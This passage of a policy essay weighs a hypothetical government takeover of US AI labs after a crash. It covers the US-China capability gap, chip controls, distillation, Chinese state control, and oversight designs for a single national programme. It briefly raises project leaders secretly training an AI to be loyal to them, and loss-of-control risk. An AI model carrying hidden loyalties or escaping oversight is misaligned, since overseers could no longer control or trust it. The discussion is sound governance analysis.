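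These gaps show how long ago an American model was as good as today's Chinese one, which can differ from the time China needs to match today's American one. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese labs would take 8.6 to 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April. They were faster on hacking, at least, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Mythos 5, released in June.

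A gap measured in months can also shrink because American labs speed up, even if China hasn't caught up. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months and 8 index points behind closed models on average since January. It also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take seven months. The four-month gap suggests that American labs have recently been moving faster than that.

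Rankings also change quickly. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index with 55 points (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and was about 3 points behind the leader. By December the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That article gives Kimi a lower score than Artificial Analysis did in October, so the index itself may have changed.

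### What would a delay do to the gap?

Suppose American progress stopped completely for six or twelve months and then resumed at its old speed. The table shows who would lead at the end of the stop and by how much, in months of progress at the old American pace.

| Gap at the start | Length of stop | Chinese labs keep pace | Chinese labs move at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | China by 2 | United States by 1 |
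| 4 months | 12 months | China by 8 | China by 2 |
| 7 months | 6 months | United States by 1 | United States by 4 |
| 7 months | 12 months | China by 5 | United States by 1 |

A takeover would be more likely to slow research than to stop it. If the gap starts at *G* months, the state programme moves at *u* times the old American pace and Chinese labs move at *c* times that pace, then after *t* months the gap is

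*G* + (*u* − *c*) × *t*

A state programme whose compute grew only 1.5 times a year might advance at about two-thirds of the private labs' earlier pace. If Chinese labs kept up that earlier pace, they would close a seven-month gap in 21 months and a four-month gap in 12. If the programme advanced at only half the earlier pace, they would close those gaps in 14 and 8 months. But if officials successfully pooled the labs' chips and methods, the programme might advance faster than private labs for a year, so its lead would grow before it shrank.

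The calculation treats China as one competitor, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier labs against a changing group of dozens in China. If Moonshot failed, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would still be trying, whereas a single American programme would have no domestic rivals to fall back on.

### Would China have the chips to use the opening?

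China's main weakness is computing power. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 cited by Just Security. The best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects them to be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip trails Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, according to the Hudson Institute. China has plenty of electricity, so it can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it struggles to make enough chips.

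Chinese companies also have less money to invest. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, according to Brookings, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four largest American spenders together expect to put about 40 times that annual amount into capital projects in 2026.

Chinese labs have avoided some of the limits by renting American chips in other countries. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, as summarised in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route. Its new rule requires a licence to ship American chips to any foreign data centre that offers Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.

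Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That roughly matches the half-pace column in the table above. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months. The Moonshot forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the damage.

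Chinese labs also learn from American models by distillation. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes such distillation as one of China's main ways of getting around its compute deficit, along with smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Halting consumer AI would remove many of the accounts that copiers can hide among, and full nationalisation would remove all of them.

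Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much they would lose without distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) argues that Chinese progress can't all come from distillation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American labs had tightened their defences. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which Moonshot built before the defences improved.

### How does Beijing control its labs?

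The Chinese state has great power over its labs without owning most of them. It uses several tools:

- **Party committees.** A company with three or more Communist Party members is supposed to have a party organisation. By the party's count, 73% of private firms had one at the end of 2017. These bodies rarely run research, but they give officials a channel into the company.
- **State shares.** In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.
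- **Licensing.** Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and 302 had done so by the end of 2024. Official guidance tells developers to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The rules exempt tools that the public can't use.
- **Travel limits.** News reports in 2025 described officials advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and some DeepSeek staff having to hand in their passports.
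- **Military-civil fusion.** Under this policy, the state encourages companies, universities and the army to share technology. The army also buys through ordinary tenders. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* mentions a study of more than 9,000 of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024.

These tools give Beijing something like priority access, plus a veto over what the public sees. Beijing can use them easily because a Chinese company can't realistically fight the state in court the way Anthropic fought the Pentagon. A 1% stake in an American lab would give a president much less power over it.

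However, military-civil fusion is hard to put into practice. A lab with too few chips for its own experiments has little computing power to spare for the army, and a lab that works openly with the military risks American sanctions. The army can also use Kimi without the lab's help, because the model is publicly available to download.

### What happened when China clamped down on consumer technology?

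Between late 2020 and 2022, Chinese regulators cracked down on the country's largest consumer technology companies to limit monopolies, financial risk and private power over data.

| Target | What regulators did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, payments | Stopped a share sale of about $34 billion two days before trading | Value fell from about $315 billion to $79 billion by July 2023 |
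| Alibaba, shopping | Fined it 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 | Yearly revenue growth fell from 41% to 2% in two years |
| Didi, taxis | Removed its app from stores in July 2021 | The app returned in January 2023, after an 8 billion yuan fine |
| Private tutoring | Banned profit from teaching school subjects | New Oriental, a large provider, cut 60,000 jobs and lost 80% of its revenue |
| Video games | Approved no new games from July 2021 to April 2022 | Industry sales fell 10% in 2022 and rose 14% in 2023 |

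An index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong fell by about 75% between February 2021 and October 2022. Venture investment fell by around 40–50% in China in 2022, depending on the source, and by about a third worldwide. The clampdown was only one cause, as Covid lockdowns, a property slump and rising American interest rates hit the same companies.

Research spending held up much better. Tencent's revenue fell by 1% in 2022, its first yearly fall as a listed company, but its research and development budget grew from 39 billion yuan in 2020 to 61 billion in 2022. Alibaba's stayed at around 56 billion. Both companies could draw on large profits, unlike a standalone AI lab today or the start-ups that lost their funding in 2022.

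The clampdown also didn't prevent China from producing strong AI labs. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, after Beijing had begun to reassure private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and did not need venture capital. But investors have remained cautious. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, and a performance gap of just 2.7% on a public leaderboard. Government funds add to the Chinese total, and nobody can say how much of the difference in investment is due to the clampdown that began in 2020.

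The tutoring ban is the closest parallel to a halt to consumer AI, because regulators closed a working market with millions of paying customers. New Oriental, a tutoring company, survived by selling farm products on live video. The state had little use for its teachers' skills, whereas an American government would rely on the researchers whose market it had just closed.

### Why has Beijing kept consumer AI running?

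The Chinese government wants AI used throughout the economy. According to Brookings, its "AI Plus" policy covers factories, hospitals, schools and public services. In 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. It could hardly meet that target while keeping people away from chatbots, which 515 million people in China were already using by June 2025.

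Consumer services also bring in money that Chinese labs can't easily raise from investors. Because the state already decides which services may open, it can restrict one feature without closing the service. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, Chinese companies switched off photo recognition in their chatbots for a few hours a day so that students couldn't use it to cheat.

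China's peacetime policy on consumer AI is a weak guide to what it would do in a war over Taiwan. Because China has much less compute than the United States, halting consumer AI would free fewer chips for its army, but the army might need them more.

### Could any other government step in?

Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers. Ministers can requisition property in an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But Google owns the company and much of its computing is abroad, so British officials might gain little more than offices if the researchers resigned. AISI gives Britain unusual expertise in testing frontier models, though it depends on labs for access to them.

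France's Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, works with the French armed forces, but its models have been some way behind the frontier. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, slightly less than OpenAI's o1-mini had scored eight months earlier. France could protect Mistral from a foreign buyer, but would struggle to pay for a frontier programme alone.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy, and are building very large data centres. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investors own shares in OpenAI and xAI. A Gulf government could seize the chips in its territory, but it would need a model to run on them, and the United States could refuse to license further chip exports.

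### What would happen abroad after an American halt?

Foreign users would lose American chatbots when Americans did, but they could switch to Chinese services more freely. DW reports that Chinese firms, facing limits on chips, focused on open models built on "good enough" technology. Those models would sell well if the best products disappeared. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of CAISI's seven cost tests.

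Chinese labs could not serve everyone themselves. If even 100 million ChatGPT users moved to Kimi's own app, Moonshot would have to find chips for them and might take some from research. But foreign cloud companies can run open-weight models on their own chips. A hosting company could manage even Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The November chip rule, as Cornelißen describes it, limits computing power offered to Chinese firms. It doesn't appear to stop a German company from running a Chinese model for German customers.

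Some governments distrust Chinese models, and several have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. They might pay Mistral or a local company to adapt open weights and check them for hidden faults. Developers who had rebuilt their products around those models might not return to American ones when service resumed, because they would have to rebuild again.

Allies would lose the American models that their hospitals, banks and armed forces use, as well as chatbots. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 made no exception for friendly countries. Britain faced a similar cutoff after it joined the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sent scientists to Los Alamos. In 1946 Congress ended almost all sharing of nuclear secrets. Britain decided to build its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained close cooperation in 1958. An ally shut out of American AI might also build its own, or share the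 cost with other countries in the same position.

Some money and researchers would probably move abroad. If investors moved a tenth of America's private AI investment to Europe, Asia and the Gulf, that $28.6 billion would be more than twice China's private AI investment. Little of it would go to China, because American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI. Researchers could join labs in London, Paris or Toronto, and The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has already fallen by 89%. But they would still need chips, and the US government controls exports of the best ones, so it could slow a rival lab run by researchers who had left the United States.

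### Could the American military lead grow anyway?

A country can lose customers and still gain military strength. Tests of public models reveal little about which models an army has on its secret networks, how many copies it can run or how well soldiers use them. In a war, as scaling01 notes, it matters whether a country has a million of the latest chips or only older, slower ones. The American advantage in compute would therefore matter more than a few months' difference on an index.

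Secrecy would also help the United States keep its lead. Chinese labs now see which abilities are possible, use American models to improve their own, and read about some of the methods. If the American programme were put under tight security, they would lose much of this. Suppose the takeover cut American progress to two-thirds of its old pace, while chip controls and the loss of American models cut Chinese progress to half. By the formula above, a seven-month lead would grow by about two months a year.

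This is plausible for the first year or two, if the programme keeps its researchers and its secrets. The Soviet Union got past the Manhattan Project's security, and a programme large enough to replace several labs would have many people to watch. Beijing might also pool its own labs' chips, which would give its best team several times as much compute without importing any more.

Over a longer period, the United States would need its allies. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come largely from the Netherlands and Japan. Those governments have accepted costly limits on sales to China partly because their own companies benefit from American technology. If Washington cut them off from American AI, it would find it harder to persuade them to keep the limits.

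## Would one state programme be safer than competing companies?

One state programme could be safer than competing companies if it protected its models from theft, used its lead to slow down, and was overseen by people it could not silence. Nobody has run such a programme for frontier AI, so most claims about its safety are forecasts. A military takeover after a crash would probably begin without most of those safeguards. Binding rules for private labs are less open to abuse, but they work only if the government has the staff and the will to enforce them.

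### The case for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a state programme in 2024, in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become superintelligent, meaning much smarter than people, and thinks a lead of a few months could then decide a war. He finds it absurd that a government would leave such a technology to a start-up.

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about spies. He argues that the American lead would vanish at once if China stole a lab's weights and methods. He thinks no private company could withstand a determined state, so the intelligence agencies would have to vet and monitor the researchers and guard the data centres.

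He also distrusts the people who run the labs. A chief executive who controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. He writes that the labs' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

He describes something closer to state direction than to full nationalisation. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Companies would develop civilian uses once the danger had passed. He presents this mainly as a prediction for 2027 or 2028, and says he is not confident that the government would run the project well.

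The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends less government control than its comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act's rules. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the recommendation aims to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sets no safety conditions.

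The journalist Spencer Ackerman instead bases his case for control on who owns AI. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and its ownership a "sovereignty question" that the public must win. He would pay the owners nothing. An earlier Forever Wars article, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, explains how the government could take advantage of a crash by using the Defense Production Act to set very low contract prices and put failing companies into receivership.

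Ackerman hopes the state would then move the industry away from war and surveillance, which is the reverse of a military takeover. But a president who wanted more of both could use the same legal powers. His plan would also have to overcome two legal obstacles, the steel seizure ruling and the constitutional right to compensation.

Even Sam Altman, who might lose his company to a state programme, said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

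### The case from innovation and liberty

Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and milder forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. His R Street Institute article, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), responds partly to Senator Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies. Thierer argues that competition shows which ideas work, because many firms try different things and customers choose between them. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms, methods and uses to support. He also fears for free speech, since AI is a technology for producing and sharing information. He would rely instead on broad taxes and general regulation.

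The history of Cold War chips and Soviet computers gives some support to Thierer's argument about innovation. But slower innovation is not always less safe, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay he warns about. His argument about liberty is therefore harder for advocates of a state programme to answer.

### Who could stop the people in charge?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" compared with several because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

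When several companies compete, each has rivals with the skill and motive to expose its bad behaviour. Competition also pushes each company to sell its best models, so other people have tools of similar strength. A single project could keep its most capable system to itself. Its leaders might secretly train the system to be loyal to them, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. Congress could require checks and balances, but Forethought doubts they would hold once the project became very powerful.

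Aschenbrenner would reply that the US military could already seize power and doesn't. But that restraint depends partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part. He argues that the chief executive of an AI lab might not need the staff's cooperation once AI is doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president in charge of a state programme.

The claim that a single project makes a coup more likely is conjecture, because no government has had such technology. There is better evidence for ordinary abuse of power. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Anthropic could sue because it was a private company with its own money and lawyers, unlike a lab inside a state programme.

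### Would a single programme be harder to steal from?

A single programme would have fewer sites to protect and more help from the intelligence agencies. If each of five labs had an independent 10% chance of having its newest model stolen by a foreign state in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single programme would be safer as long as its own chance of theft stayed below that.

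It might not stay that low. Forethought expects rivals to attack a single programme sooner and harder, and a thief who got in would find every lab's methods in one place. A very large programme would also have more staff and buildings to watch.

There is fairly good evidence that private labs were poorly protected. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Labs may have improved since. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that foreign powers have probably penetrated the labs already. It also warns that a national project would inherit any sabotaged parts in its supply chain, and that making the parts in the United States instead would take years.

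The government could improve security without owning the labs or their data centres. It could set standards for all labs, share intelligence with them and help to guard the largest data centres.

### Would it slow down?

A private lab that delays a model for longer than its lead over its nearest competitor falls behind. Suppose the best American lab is one month ahead of another American lab and seven months ahead of China. If it spends three months on safety checks, it falls two months behind its domestic rival. A single American programme could spend the same three months and still be four months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead.

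The labs' behaviour suggests that competition makes it hard to slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of rival companies supported Dario Amodei after he called for a slower pace in September 2026. If they all want to slow down but don't, each may be afraid of being the only one to do so.

A state programme might not slow down even if it could. If a president had justified a takeover by the need to beat China, a pause would look like failure. Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because of the threat from Germany, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany no longer posed that threat.

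Military goals could also push safety work aside. The Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse, and it may treat a cautious model as faulty. But armed forces can take safety seriously when an accident would destroy their own equipment. The US Navy says it has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. The Navy's engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands frontier models, so this record is only mildly reassuring.

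Competing labs could also agree to slow down together. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal urging them to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. Such a deal would need protection from competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.

### How might China and others react?

According to Forethought, China might see an American programme as a threat and respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The programme could then speed up the race with China even if it reduced competition between American companies.

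Beijing would have reason to worry if it believed American officials' talk of decisive superiority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which AI progress speeds up so much that the first project to build AGI becomes something like a world government. A rival that thought this likely might attack the programme before it succeeded. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely, because other states respond to the description.

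In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as high risk for war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule, but low risk for misuse by criminals or terrorists. They rate private development under light regulation as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium risk for war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that the present course could well end in human extinction. Barnett and Scher prefer an international system that could halt dangerous AI development, and admit it would be difficult to set up.

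No one has direct evidence of how China would respond to a takeover, but the reaction of other countries is easier to see. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman thinks the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic has made some governments consider building their own AI from Chinese open models, according to UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*. A takeover would give them a stronger reason to do so.

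### What oversight would a state programme need?

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI, but sets out what would make such a project less dangerous:

- **A board that can say no.** Congress would give technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for existing models.
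- **Separate risk monitors.** One team would estimate the chance of disaster at each stage, and the people managing the risks would not control it. Internal auditors would check both.
- **Rules for stopping.** Leaders and technical staff could each call an emergency pause. At set points, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue.
- **Protected dissent.** A representative could put forward a worried employee's case anonymously, and someone would have to resolve it.

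She also recommends an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on expert interviews and existing institutions, but no AI project has tried the whole system. The board would depend on the president not replacing or ignoring its members. All these bodies would be part of the government, so they could not fully replace the customers, academics and journalists who now find faults in public models.

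### Sharing control with companies and allies

Belfield proposes a partnership among companies, the United States and its allies. They would start with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, and later bring in the remaining frontier projects. An international agency would inspect AI development, and countries that refused inspection could not import the best chips. Belfield thinks the partnership could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than projects led by large technology companies or by one state.

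Forethought has examined a similar coalition modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members treated satellites as shared commercial infrastructure. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, which made the organisation acceptable to Washington but left its partners with limited power to restrain it, a problem that a coalition for AI would share.

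Allied officials inside the programme could notice abuses that American staff were afraid to report. Allies would also bring more talent and better access to the chip supply chain. But more countries would hold the programme's secrets, and China would still be outside it. Belfield expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build, which is too slow for a government responding to a crash.

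### Regulating private labs

Amodei's November proposals would leave ownership alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause and asks Congress for five things, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

1. Labs would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or began using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
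2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees.
4. Labs would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

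The last two address the race directly, because a lab would know that its American rivals had to wait too. To stop China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei wants stricter chip controls, better security and action against copying. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model to help with research on future ones, a much shorter wait than Amodei wants the law to require.

A company that is already ahead may gain from rules that slow its competitors, so Amodei's proposals need scrutiny from people who don't sell AI. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but one policy scholar told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation.

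A bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is less demanding. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report accidents and accept audits by licensed organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI argues that legislation is urgent because officials now act against labs without a fair process, under laws not written for frontier AI.

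Weak rules could make people feel safer than they are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government's AI testing centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If the centre misses its deadline, the lab can release the model anyway. Such a rule would do little unless the centre had enough staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

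### How the options compare

| Option | Theft of models | Pressure to race | Outside scrutiny | Abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing labs that make voluntary promises | Several targets with uneven security | Strong | Users, rivals and academics can test released models | Executives have great power, but rivals limit it |
| Private labs under binding rules | Several targets with a common minimum standard | Weaker at home, unchanged with China | The same, plus evaluators inside the labs | Officials could misuse the power to block models, but labs could sue |
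| Allied public-private project | Fewer targets, but secrets spread over several countries | Weaker among allies | Partner governments can inspect | Partners can restrain the United States if they have real votes |
| One national programme | Fewest targets and most valuable to a thief | Weak at home, perhaps stronger with China | Mostly officials with security clearances | Few people outside could resist |

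The strongest argument for a national programme is that it could better protect AI from theft. Like a national programme, binding rules could reduce the pressure to race, but they would keep the independent companies that can expose or challenge the government. Regulation therefore looks safer while AI advances slowly enough for officials to keep up. If AI began to change from week to week, as Aschenbrenner expects, his argument for a single chain of command would become stronger.

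### Why a takeover after a crash would be different

Most advocates have a planned programme in mind. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start a couple of years before the most dangerous models arrive, to give it time to improve security and get a merged lab working. He expects Congress to fund the programme and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

After a crash, the government would get whichever labs had run out of money. If Google stayed private, the domestic race would continue and spies would still have more than one target.

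The crash would already have slowed that race, and public money would speed it up again. If a state programme added compute faster than private labs could during the slump, the takeover would bring dangerous models sooner than leaving the industry alone. The takeover would make AI development safer only if officials used the extra compute for safety, and a programme with military goals would also have military uses for it.

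A rescue would also leave little time to design oversight. The government agreed on the AIG rescue in one day. An AI lab taken over that quickly might have a new military customer before it had a board with the power to stop a training run.

Congress would have the most influence just before it approved the money. It could make funding conditional on an independent board, outside evaluators and protection for staff who report dangers. It could also set a date for returning the labs to private owners, as it did for the railways in 1918.
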